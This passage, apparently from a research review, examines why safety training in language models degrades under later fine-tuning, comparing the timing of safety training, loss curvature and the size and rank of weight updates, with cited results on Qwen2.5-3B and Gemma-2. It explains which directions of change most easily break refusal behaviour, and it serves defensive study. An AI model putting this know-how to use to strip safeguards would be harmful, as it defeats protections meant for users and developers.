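The curvature part mattered more as the share of fine-tuning data rose, and the loss became sharper along the direction in which the model reverted. Safety training in a separate final stage, with no other data, is the extreme case, so it may leave the model at a point where even unrelated training steps badly damage safety. This would explain why timing matters without referring to rank, but the evidence comes from a model with 70 million parameters, far smaller than those that developers train to refuse.

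A fair test of timing would train two models on the same safety examples, one during pretraining and the other afterward, and then give both the same further training. The amount of safety data would have to match because, under the spring theory, durability depends on the amount of data rather than on its timing.

### The size of the update

The size of an update is the simplest alternative to its rank, and it predicts damage fairly well when the training data stays the same. In Ponkshe and colleagues' experiments, harmfulness rose as they kept more of an update's energy, even when they chose the directions at random. For Qwen2.5-3B, keeping 1, 50 and 99 percent of a random matrix's directions gave harmfulness scores of 1.45, 1.57 and 1.83 after the mixed training.

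The size of the safety update could also matter, but the LoX results are mixed. A larger update was associated with better resistance to training on mathematics, yet strengthening six of the update's directions protected the model from training on Alpaca better than enlarging the whole update did.

Across different kinds of training, a small change in a sensitive direction can do more damage than a large one elsewhere. If the distances in AsFT are comparable between directions, as its definition of the safety landscape implies, Gemma-2 remained safe under a change 67 times as large along the alignment direction as along the harmful direction. A change in the harmful direction could then break the model's safety with less than 1/4,000 of the energy of a change that leaves it safe in the alignment direction.
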